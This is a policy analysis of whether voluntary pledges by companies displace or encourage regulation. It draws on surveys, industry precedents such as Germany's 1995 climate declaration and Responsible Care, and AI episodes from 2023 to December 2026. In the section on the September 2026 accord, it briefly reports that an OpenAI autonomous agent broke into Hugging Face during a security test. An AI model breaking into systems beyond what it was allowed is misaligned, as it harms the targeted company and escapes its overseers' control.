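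The two results are compatible, because the seven-country analysis also controlled for perceived risk. This helps show whether trust matters separately from risk, but it would hide the most likely way for a pledge to weaken support for regulation. A pledge might lead people to trust a company, and that trust might make AI seem less dangerous, which could reduce their demand for regulation. Comparing only people who feel equally safe removes this effect. The 2017 carbon removal experiment pointed to a similar effect, through how threatening climate change seemed.

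Neither survey can show that this happens with AI, since people may trust the companies because they already think AI is harmless.

#### When people prefer company rules

The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports a 2024 survey in eight countries about who should deal with false information and other harmful content online. Most respondents wanted platform companies, rather than governments, to be responsible.

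Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were in both this survey and the seven-country AI survey. In all three, people tended to prefer that companies handle online content and that government handle AI. This is probably because a government that moderates content can silence its critics, whereas government testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities seems less threatening. If so, a company's pledge about what its chatbot may say could satisfy people who would reject a similar pledge about weapons or policing.

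In the Reuters Institute survey, many of the people who preferred company responsibility also felt strongly that platforms should do more. Someone can want companies to be responsible and still be unhappy with how they behave. A poll that asks only who should be in charge can't show what that person would do if the companies broke their promises.

All of these polls measure opinion at one moment. If 70% of Americans support an AI law after companies have made a pledge, the pledge may have lowered support from 80%, raised it from 60% or had no effect. A strong majority for regulation is therefore not evidence against displacement.

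### The missing AI experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people hear about an AI company's pledge and then measured how much they want a law. The closest experiment is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model had subjective experience. Some learned that the model had safeguards against painful experiences, some that it had none, and others nothing about safeguards. The survey then measured support for the company's project. Someone reassured by the safeguards could support the project and still want a law, so the results don't show whether safeguards reduce demand for regulation.

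The studies described above suggest how to design a better experiment. Everyone would start by reading the same short text about the dangers of advanced AI. Otherwise a text about a pledge to prevent disasters might alarm people who hadn't heard about those disasters, and the researchers couldn't tell the effect of the pledge from the effect of the alarm. Participants would then join one of five groups at random:

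| Group | Additional information |
| --- | --- |
| No pledge | None |
| Unrelated pledge | The leading AI companies promise to cut the emissions of their data centres |
| Safety pledge | The companies promise to let outside experts test their systems before release |
| Safety pledge with limits | The same promise, plus a statement that no law obliges the companies to keep it |
| Safety pledge with a request | The same promise, plus a statement that the companies want Congress to make it law |

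The unrelated pledge would serve the same purpose as the pension nudge. If it lowered support for an AI safety law as much as the safety pledge did, people would be reacting to companies seeming responsible rather than concluding that the danger had been dealt with. The statement about limits would test whether disclosure works as well for pledges as it did for nudges. The request to Congress would test whether a pledge acts as an endorsement of a law when companies explicitly say they want one, as some heads of AI companies have.

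In the three groups that read about a safety pledge, the researchers could also vary how many companies signed it. If a pledge signed by all the leading companies has a larger effect on support for regulation than one signed by half of them, even when the broader pledge is weaker, the Stanford result on breadth would apply to AI too.

Participants would then rate two laws. One would turn the promise into a legal duty, with fines for companies that skip the tests. The other would require companies to get a government licence before they train their most powerful systems. Asking about both would help to separate three possible reactions to the safety pledge:

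| Reaction | Support for the testing law | Support for the licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The companies have dealt with the problem | Falls | Falls |
| The companies have shown that the problem is serious | Rises | Rises |
| The companies have shown what a reasonable rule looks like | Rises | Falls |

The last reaction would be the hardest to judge, because it is good news only if outside testing is enough, and no opinion survey can determine that.

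The experiment would need about 1,370 people in each group, or nearly 7,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall in support for a law at the usual level of significance. This assumes that 70% of the group that reads about no pledge supports the law. Detecting a 15-point fall, like the one in the first nudge experiment, would take only about 160 people per group. If the researchers found no effect, they would also have to report how large an effect they could rule out, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did for solar geoengineering. A 5-point fall could defeat a law with 52% support in a referendum, though it would matter little to one with 70%.

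Legislators would be more informative than the public, but there are far fewer of them. If 14% of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators took part, the same rate as in the alumni experiment, there would be about 1,000 participants. With only two groups, one with the safety pledge and one without, the experiment could detect a fall in support of about 8 points. That would be enough if pledges affect legislators as strongly as the nudge affected the policy alumni, whose support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points.

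It would also help to ask legislators to choose among bills, because they can support any number of bills in a survey but have time for only some of them in a real session. The researchers could give each legislator a list of ten bills, say that only three can get a hearing this year, and test whether the pledge makes them less likely to choose the AI bill. A pledge could keep a bill from getting a hearing even if every legislator still claimed to support it.

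The largest practical problem is that many participants have already heard about AI pledges. After the publicity for the White House accord, even a control group that reads about no pledge would include people who know of one, which would make any effect look smaller than it is. Researchers could reduce the problem by using a real but little-known commitment, or by recruiting participants before companies announce a new one. They could also invent a pledge and tell participants afterwards, but many legislators would resent being deceived.

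A field experiment would come closer to real decisions. A group campaigning for a state AI bill could write to every legislator and mention the companies' pledge in a random half of the letters. Researchers would compare how many legislators in each half agreed to sponsor the bill. It would be hard to find a willing group, because if pledges do displace laws, mentioning the pledge would reduce support for the group's own bill.

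## What happened to regulation after voluntary programmes in other industries

Companies in other industries have made promises while governments were considering binding rules, often long enough ago that we know the outcome. The most useful cases involve a specific rule, with records of why officials held it back and whether it was adopted later.

### Germany's climate declaration of 1995

In November 1990 the German cabinet decided to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 25% by 2005. It was considering an ordinance requiring companies to use their waste heat, and a tax on energy or carbon dioxide. Kohlhaas and Praetorius, in *Selbstverpflichtungen und Klimaschutz*, wrote that industry had repeatedly offered voluntary cuts as an alternative to both.

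The European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study of the resulting declaration, traces the talks back to 1990. They slowed in 1992 and revived in December 1994, when Germany was about to host a UN climate conference and the government threatened to introduce both measures. In March 1995, 15 industry associations promised to cut emissions by "up to 20%" by 2005. They joined mainly to block the ordinance and avoid the tax. Some had worried that they would make a pledge and be taxed anyway.

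The government openly linked the pledge to the ordinance in its May 1995 answers to questions from the opposition Social Democrats, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Widersprüche zwischen Ankündigungen und Taten in der deutschen Klimaschutzpolitik* (1995). It denied that the pledge replaced its climate programme, but confirmed that it was setting the ordinance aside "for the time being" to give private initiatives priority. It would reconsider if industry missed its targets. The Social Democrats also quoted the environment minister, Angela Merkel, as saying that measures were on hold while the government watched whether industry kept its promises, and suggesting another discussion in three or four years.

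The declaration can't have caused Germany to drop its plan for a national tax. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had said in September 1992, two and a half years earlier, that Germany no longer planned one, because the European Commission had proposed a tax for at least the whole of Europe. Industry's earlier offers might have contributed, since the associations had written a letter of intent in 1991, but that wasn't the reason Kohl gave. By 1995 the government would accept only a tax that applied at least across the EU, and it promised to press for one that took full account of industry's own efforts.

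Germany introduced a national tax anyway after the Social Democrats and Greens won power in 1998, and no longer waited for the rest of the EU. The Irish Times' *Germany considers reforms to 20-year-old ‘eco-tax’* describes the Greens as the driving force behind the reform. According to the IEA's *Ecological Tax Reform*, taxes on motor and heating fuels rose on 1 April 1999 and a new electricity tax began the same day, with further increases planned each year until 2003. So if the declaration had any effect on the tax, it was a delay of about four years.

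The declaration may also have made the tax weaker. *Competitiveness Impacts of the German Electricity Tax* reports that manufacturers that used a lot of electricity got up to about 80% off the full rate. These reductions were meant to protect their competitiveness, and the government might have granted them without any pledge. But the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* records that in November 2000 industry promised deeper emissions cuts, and in return the government agreed to take industry's contribution into account in the tax and to postpone regulation again.

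The waste heat ordinance never came into force. In 1997 the Social Democrats proposed a motion in parliament calling for it, but in March 1998 the governing parties on the environment committee voted to reject the motion. Their majority called the pledges an efficient way to protect the climate, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Selbstverpflichtungserklärung deutscher Wirtschafts- und Industrieverbände zum Klimaschutz* (1998). Germany did not impose a general duty on larger energy users to avoid and reuse waste heat until its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. The evidence that the pledges displaced regulation is therefore much stronger for the ordinance than for the tax.

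### What German industry gave in return

Almost all of the 1995 targets were for "specific" emissions, meaning emissions per unit of output. If a factory cuts these by 20% while its output grows by 25%, its total emissions don't change. The declaration's targets were also measured from 1987, before reunification, so some of the later fall in eastern Germany's emissions counted towards them. Between 1987 and 1994, emissions fell by about half in the east, where much of the old economy collapsed, and rose by about 1% in the west.

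Campaigners and research institutes criticised this, and industry published a stronger version in 1996. It covered 19 associations, 12 of which set total as well as specific targets, and it used 1990 as the base year and had an outside institute check the figures. Even so, Kübler (*German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, 1998) found that by 1994 and 1995 industry had already achieved most of what it promised for 2005. The associations in the 1996 version represented about 80% of industrial energy use, so the declaration did have breadth, the feature that mattered most in the survey experiments that Malhotra (2019) summarises.

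Industry may have avoided a law by promising very little, but it may also have promised little because a law was unlikely. When the environment committee debated the Social Democrats' motion, the Greens said that everyone in the talks had known that environmental officials had nothing to threaten industry with. If the Greens were right, the pledge mostly filled a gap where no law was coming. The theory of strategic self-regulation is consistent with both explanations, because companies offer little when the threat of regulation is weak and also when the regulator can't tell how little it is getting.

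Rennings, Brockmann and Bergmann (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Protection*, compare a German environment minister who presents a draft ordinance to a torturer who shows the victim his instruments. Sometimes a government presents a draft to obtain a pledge and never means to pass it. If the draft is then dropped, an outsider who sees only the draft and the pledge can't tell whether the government gave up a law it meant to pass.

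Rennings and colleagues give a clearer example, the disposal of old cars, where the voluntary pledge can be compared directly with the rule it replaced. A complete draft ordinance existed by 1992, with all the essential elements of the pledge that carmakers made in 1996. The pledge set weaker quotas than the government had originally wanted and a weaker rule on how long carmakers would take cars back free of charge. In 2000 an EU directive required producers to bear all or a significant part of the cost of taking cars back, so regulation was delayed here too.

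### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, three years after its Canadian counterpart. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as plant safety and pollution.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 made companies tell local authorities about the hazardous chemicals they stored and report their toxic releases every year. Responsible Care began in the United States two years later, too late to prevent that law. It also didn't stop Congress from going further in 1990, when amendments to the Clean Air Act required plants to plan for accidental releases and created a federal board to investigate chemical accidents. The programme may have prevented even stricter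 rules, but it is hard to name a bill from those years that officials dropped because of it.

A better candidate for such a delay came after the attacks of September 2001, when Senator Jon Corzine proposed federal rules on the security of chemical plants. A Senate committee approved his bill unanimously in July 2002, but it never became law. The trade association opposed the bill and had just added a security code to Responsible Care. In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate plant security. This sequence is consistent with the voluntary code delaying regulation by about four years, but the industry also lobbied hard against the bill, and lobbying alone could have stopped it.

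Studies of pollution by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, are discouraging. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members were reducing their releases more slowly than other chemical companies. They attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let companies join for the reputation without doing what the programme required. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Their data end in 2001, before the programme required outside audits, so the estimate covers only its weaker years.

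Both studies relied on the release reports that the 1986 law required. Without that law, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond the companies' own claims.

### The 33/50 programme and inspections

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with national goals of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The baseline for these goals was 1988, so, as in Germany, some of the progress came before any company had made a commitment. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that companies could choose which releases to cut and could abandon their commitments.

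Before the 33/50 programme began, Congress had already listed its 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and told the EPA to write binding standards for the industries that emitted them. About 70% of the releases the programme covered went into the air. The EPA went on to write the standards, so 33/50 doesn't look like a case in which a voluntary scheme prevented a law.

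A voluntary pollution programme may have weakened the enforcement of existing laws. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators rewarded participants with fewer inspections. They also found that companies joined partly because they expected this reward, and that the programme reduced pollution.

According to Resources, the EPA had said that participants in 33/50 would get no relaxed oversight or enforcement. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) accordingly treat 33/50 as a programme with no specific incentive to take part, which is true of its written terms. German officials named the pledge as their reason for holding back a rule, whereas the EPA denied any such exchange. It took enforcement data to find the effect, which a review of the laws passed would have missed.

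Fewer inspections aren't necessarily bad. If participants really were cleaner, an agency with few inspectors might do better to inspect other companies. But inspectors also check for breaches unrelated to the promised cuts, and a company that joined to avoid inspections may need them most.

### A voluntary food safety method that became law

Voluntary practice sometimes becomes binding. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army on food for astronauts. Testing enough of the finished food to be sure it was safe would have used up most of it, so they identified the steps in production where contamination could get in or survive, such as cooking, and monitored those steps. This method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP.

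Pillsbury then used the method for its ordinary products, and other companies adopted it. The US Food and Drug Administration required it for seafood in 1995, and the Department of Agriculture required it for meat and poultry in 1996. Companies had shown that the method worked in real factories, which lowered *K*, the political difficulty of passing a law in the earlier pledge example.

HACCP took about three decades to become mandatory, though, and the companies weren't the only cause. In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children, and the government came under pressure to change how it inspected meat. HACCP was already available for officials to require. It began as a way of making food safe, and nobody offered it to the government in exchange for not regulating, so it is a better precedent for the safety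 methods a company uses than for a public promise.

### Why pledges and stalled laws occur together

Even with more cases, counting how often laws stall after companies make pledges would not by itself show whether the pledges caused the delay. Companies volunteer when they are threatened with regulation, so industries that make pledges already differ from those that don't.

Suppose that 50 of 100 industries face a bill to regulate them, and that 40 of those 50 make a pledge, compared with only 5 of the other 50. Suppose also that pledges have no effect, and that 60% of bills stall whether or not the industry has made a pledge.

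| | Bill stalled | Bill passed | No bill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industries with a pledge | 24 | 16 | 5 | 45 |
| Industries without a pledge | 6 | 4 | 45 | 55 |

Pledges had no effect here, but both stalled bills and new laws were more common in industries with a pledge. Bills stalled in 53% of those industries and 11% of the rest, while new laws passed in 36% and 7%. A researcher who counts stalled bills therefore wrongly concludes that pledges displace laws, and one who counts new laws wrongly concludes that pledges bring them about.

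The remedy in this example is to compare only industries that faced a bill. Among these, 60% of bills stalled whether or not the industry had made a pledge. Real threats of regulation vary in strength, and companies know more about them than researchers do. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states with more environmentalists. Those environmentalists could also press for new laws or stricter inspections, so simply comparing participants with non-participants would confuse the environmentalists' influence with the programme's.

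With thousands of plants, researchers can look for a factor that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used regulatory pressure on the parent company, assuming it didn't directly change pollution at the individual plant. That assumption can be challenged, but the data at least allow a comparison. Germany had one national declaration and one government, so there is nothing to compare them with.

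The evidence for the German case has to come from documents instead. Selection can explain why industry improved its offer in the months after the government's threat, but not why the government then said it was holding back the ordinance to give the pledge priority. An official reason can be an excuse, as it may have been for Newt Gingrich on geoengineering, and the governing parties had little enthusiasm for the ordinance in 1998. But the government's statement is still evidence that a correlation between pledges and stalled laws can't provide.

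### What these cases add to the climate studies

Even in the European case studies of carbon removal, it is hard to identify a particular emissions cut that a government would otherwise have made. The German record is more specific. It includes the name of the ordinance, the dates of the threat and the pledge, and the government's own explanation. The German case is also relevant to voluntary AI governance because it involves a promise in place of a rule.

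A single pledge can affect two rules differently. One party wanted the energy tax enough to pass it after winning an election. The parties that had supported the waste heat ordinance in opposition did not adopt it once they were in power, and in 2000 they agreed to postpone regulation in return for another pledge. A technical rule that few voters have heard of may be easier to displace permanently than a tax that a party campaigns on.

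These cases don't show how often pledges displace laws. They are well known partly because someone suspected a bargain, and a pledge that failed to stop a law may never be studied. A better study would sample draft rules, including those that no company tried to prevent, and follow each one until it was adopted or dropped.

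## What happened to regulation after AI companies made pledges

Leading AI companies have been making joint safety pledges since July 2023, long enough to compare several of them with the laws that followed, or didn't. As in the German case, the evidence comes mostly from documents. Three questions help in reading them:

1. Was a binding proposal live, meaning that somebody with the power to advance it was working on it?
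2. Did decision makers give pledges as a reason not to act?
3. Did a later law copy what companies had pledged?

The first two questions help distinguish pledges that displaced regulation from pledges that filled a vacuum. A law that copies a pledge suggests crowding in, where the pledge encouraged regulation, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because companies and legislators often get their ideas from the same experts.

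| Episode | Binding rule live? | Pledges given as a reason not to act? | Did law copy them? | Classification | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing near a vote | No | Partly, in an order since revoked | Vacuum-filling, then brief crowding in | Moderate |
| Codes of conduct in the EU, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by three governments | Partly | Failed attempt at displacement | High |
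| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Not in the veto message | Vetoed | Other causes | Moderate |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Crowding in | Moderate |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | No clear sign | Yes, largely through California's law | Indirect crowding in | Moderate |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly indirect crowding in | Low |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes, but stalled | Yes, by the administration's allies | Not yet | Vacuum-filling so far | Moderate up to December 2026, low beyond |

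### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to attack their own systems in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks and protect their model weights. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered none of the models then on the market, only more powerful ones.

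Senators were holding hearings and publishing outlines, but no bill to regulate the most capable models was close to a vote. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien mention a bipartisan proposal from that summer that would only have examined whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. They thought it was too early to tell whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

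When the White House announced the commitments, it also said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, so it was not offering them as a reason to leave the companies unregulated. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden signed the order on 30 October. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, their red-teaming results and how they protected model weights. These requirements overlap considerably with the July commitments, so this looks like crowding in, though Biden's staff had planned the order before the companies signed.

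In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) paired another company pledge with new official guidance on managing AI risks, which was also voluntary. Congress passed no law to back up President Biden's binding executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The companies' voluntary commitments remained in place because no later president needed to cancel them.

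### Did the companies keep their commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept their pledges. The four researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company got a 1 only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

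| Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All 16 | About 53% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |

Companies best kept the pledges that already served their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do to market them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is mostly a result of the scoring method, because half the companies made no such models and usually got full marks by default.

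Security of model weights had the lowest average score. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got all three points, so the 16 companies together had at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

A low score may just mean that a company disclosed little, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company with a high score might have done the same things without signing. The researchers suggest that future pledges require companies to publish what they did for each commitment, partly so outsiders can judge whether the pledge made any difference.

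A pledge has to reassure lawmakers in order to displace a law, so one might expect a poor record to make displacement less likely. In the earlier pledge example with *K* = 7, a pledge of 4 units blocks the law if lawmakers take it at face value. If they believed companies would deliver only 53% of it, they would count it as about 2 units, and the law would pass. If they went by OpenAI's score of 83%, they would count it as 3.3 units, and the law would still fail. (The study measured disclosure, not control, so this is only an illustration.)

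But lawmakers can't discount a pledge because of poor compliance until they have seen evidence of it. The study appeared in 2025, two years after the first companies signed. Before that, the main check was an article in MIT Technology Review, which had asked the original seven companies what they had done and received replies from six. A pledge reassures people when companies announce it, while evidence of weak compliance arrives later, if anyone collects it. The companies a law would mainly target also have the best scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

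### Europe's codes of conduct

The clearest attempt to replace a binding AI rule with a voluntary one came from governments. In November 2023, the European Union was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted the Act to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. France and Germany, which each had a promising developer (Mistral and Aleph Alpha), argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

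When the European Union was close to adopting binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. They failed within weeks. On 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed to include binding duties for these developers in the AI Act. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gives the European Commission power to fine the developers from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These requirements resemble the promises companies had made in Washington.

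The three governments may have weakened the Act without stopping it, since its heavier duties apply only to the most capable models. But negotiators were already discussing this tiered approach before the joint paper appeared, so it is poor evidence of partial displacement.

The process did produce a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the law, unlike a company that stays out of a White House pledge. The three governments had wanted to rely on codes that didn't exist yet. Egorov and Harstad's model helps explain what they were attempting, because in it the mere possibility of self-regulation is enough to delay a rule.

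### California's two bills

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below thresholds they had set. On the same day, the California Senate passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models.

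State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, used companies' pledges to argue for it. When OpenAI objected that such rules belonged at the federal level, he replied that the bill would require large developers to do what they had already promised. A company that means to keep its promise would find this argument hard to answer. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

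Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. He mentioned guidance that a federal institute was preparing, but he did not argue that companies' promises made the bill unnecessary. Companies had lobbied him hard, and he could have left out his real reasons, so the message is evidence against displacement but doesn't rule it out.

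Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that reporting had to become mandatory because not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. This is the most direct statement in any of these episodes of how a pledge can lead to a law. The legislature took the companies' existing practice as evidence that the requirements were feasible, and their uneven performance as evidence that a voluntary version wasn't enough.

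In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If California had accepted this in full, a company could have complied with state law by signing a voluntary agreement with another government authority.

SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed:

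| Measure | Seoul pledge | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't release a model if its risks are too high | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | Yes | Only if the company's framework requires it |
| Be able to shut the model down | No | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | Yes | No |

SB 53 omits the two measures that companies hadn't pledged, shutdown and yearly audits. It also omits a direct ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous, which they had more or less pledged. A company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. This fits the earlier suggestion that a pledge might raise support for a law that copies it and lower support for a stricter one. But Newsom had another reason to sign a narrower bill, because the experts he asked for advice after his veto had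 emphasised transparency in their report. There is fairly good evidence that pledges helped to produce SB 53, but only circumstantial evidence that they helped to remove the stricter measures.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the rest close to California's law. She said it built on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

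A pledge by 16 companies had become part of the law in two large states, although New York took its version mainly from California. Hochul's remark also suggests that federal inaction made her more willing to act. If a federal pledge helps keep Congress from legislating, it could increase demand for state laws, as long as Congress doesn't override them.

Illinois took up its own AI bill, SB 315, with those precedents available. By then, legislators who wanted a transparency rule could copy it from a statute rather than from the original pledges. This makes the pledges' influence very hard to isolate, so any label for Illinois is a guess.

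### The accord of September 2026

Pressure for a federal law was much stronger in September 2026 than in 2023. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* described a "sudden groundswell" for federal intervention afterward. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. As written, it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

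OpenAI had already asked for a federal law. In June it published a blueprint for writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The White House preferred voluntary arrangements well before the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials met the leading companies in August to discuss how the government would treat such models, and kept the resulting rulebook private. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

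Members of Congress had plenty of proposals in September, but none was moving:

- **14 September:** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.
- **16 September:** Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut".
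- **29 September, before dawn:** Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill.
- **29 September:** Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass an AI safety bill, and Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Six companies signed the accord at the White House that day.

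Cruz objected to a safety bill on the day of the accord, but this was probably not displacement. His own talks had stalled before anyone signed, and he said the obstacle was a lack of bipartisan agreement. Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill had nothing to do with pledges either. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he feared an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software. He offered a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. A study can also substitute for a law, and legislators can propose one without help from companies.

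Federal inaction also had other causes, including the coming election, disagreement over state laws, Republican support for limited government, fear of losing ground to China, and AI's importance to the stock market.

#### From the accord to December 2026

The midterm elections in November changed the outlook for AI regulation. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, grew out of a June draft. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Lau and colleagues write that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws and add audit requirements,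 and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

By 4 December there was still no federal law of this kind. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

Meanwhile the accord became more specific. Officials met the signatories in early December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they set. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee at each company review compliance by that date.

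Companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model offer more as the threat of a law grows, at least until preventing it becomes too expensive. The December dates fit that pattern, since they came a month after the elections made a law more likely. They would also fit a routine effort to carry out an agreement that began as a single page. Either way, the first results are due just as the new Congress begins work, when they could do the most to reassure it.

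### The case for each reading

**Displacement.** The best evidence for the accord's critics, such as Gary Marcus and Tom Wheeler, is what its supporters said. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, as saying that the new accountability "is not something that requires new legislation from Congress". The German government said something similar about the waste heat ordinance. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

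Unlike Sacks, House Speaker Mike Johnson had the power to drop a bill, since he largely controlled which bills reached a vote in the House. Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that he had joined Trump in presenting the accord. But Johnson also told Fox Business that alarm about AI was a Chinese "psy-op", a belief that gave him a reason to oppose a law even without the accord.

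The possibility that earlier pledges helped prolong the lack of regulation is harder to dismiss. The statements and bills all came after companies had made pledges, so they can't show what would have happened without the pledges.

Timing is the main evidence that the pledges filled a regulatory vacuum, and it is strong for the weeks around the accord. Law firms with AI clients describe the same order of events. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, includes voluntary commitments in a comparison of AI governance arrangements because they govern the most capable systems in practice. He doesn't claim that they prevented something better from replacing them. He acknowledges that his ratings can't separate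 the effect of powerful models from the effect of weak institutions.

Still, a president who opposes regulation can defend that position more easily if he can point to an agreement that provides for auditors and board committees. The accord could have helped him keep refusing regulation, even if he was never going to accept it that month.

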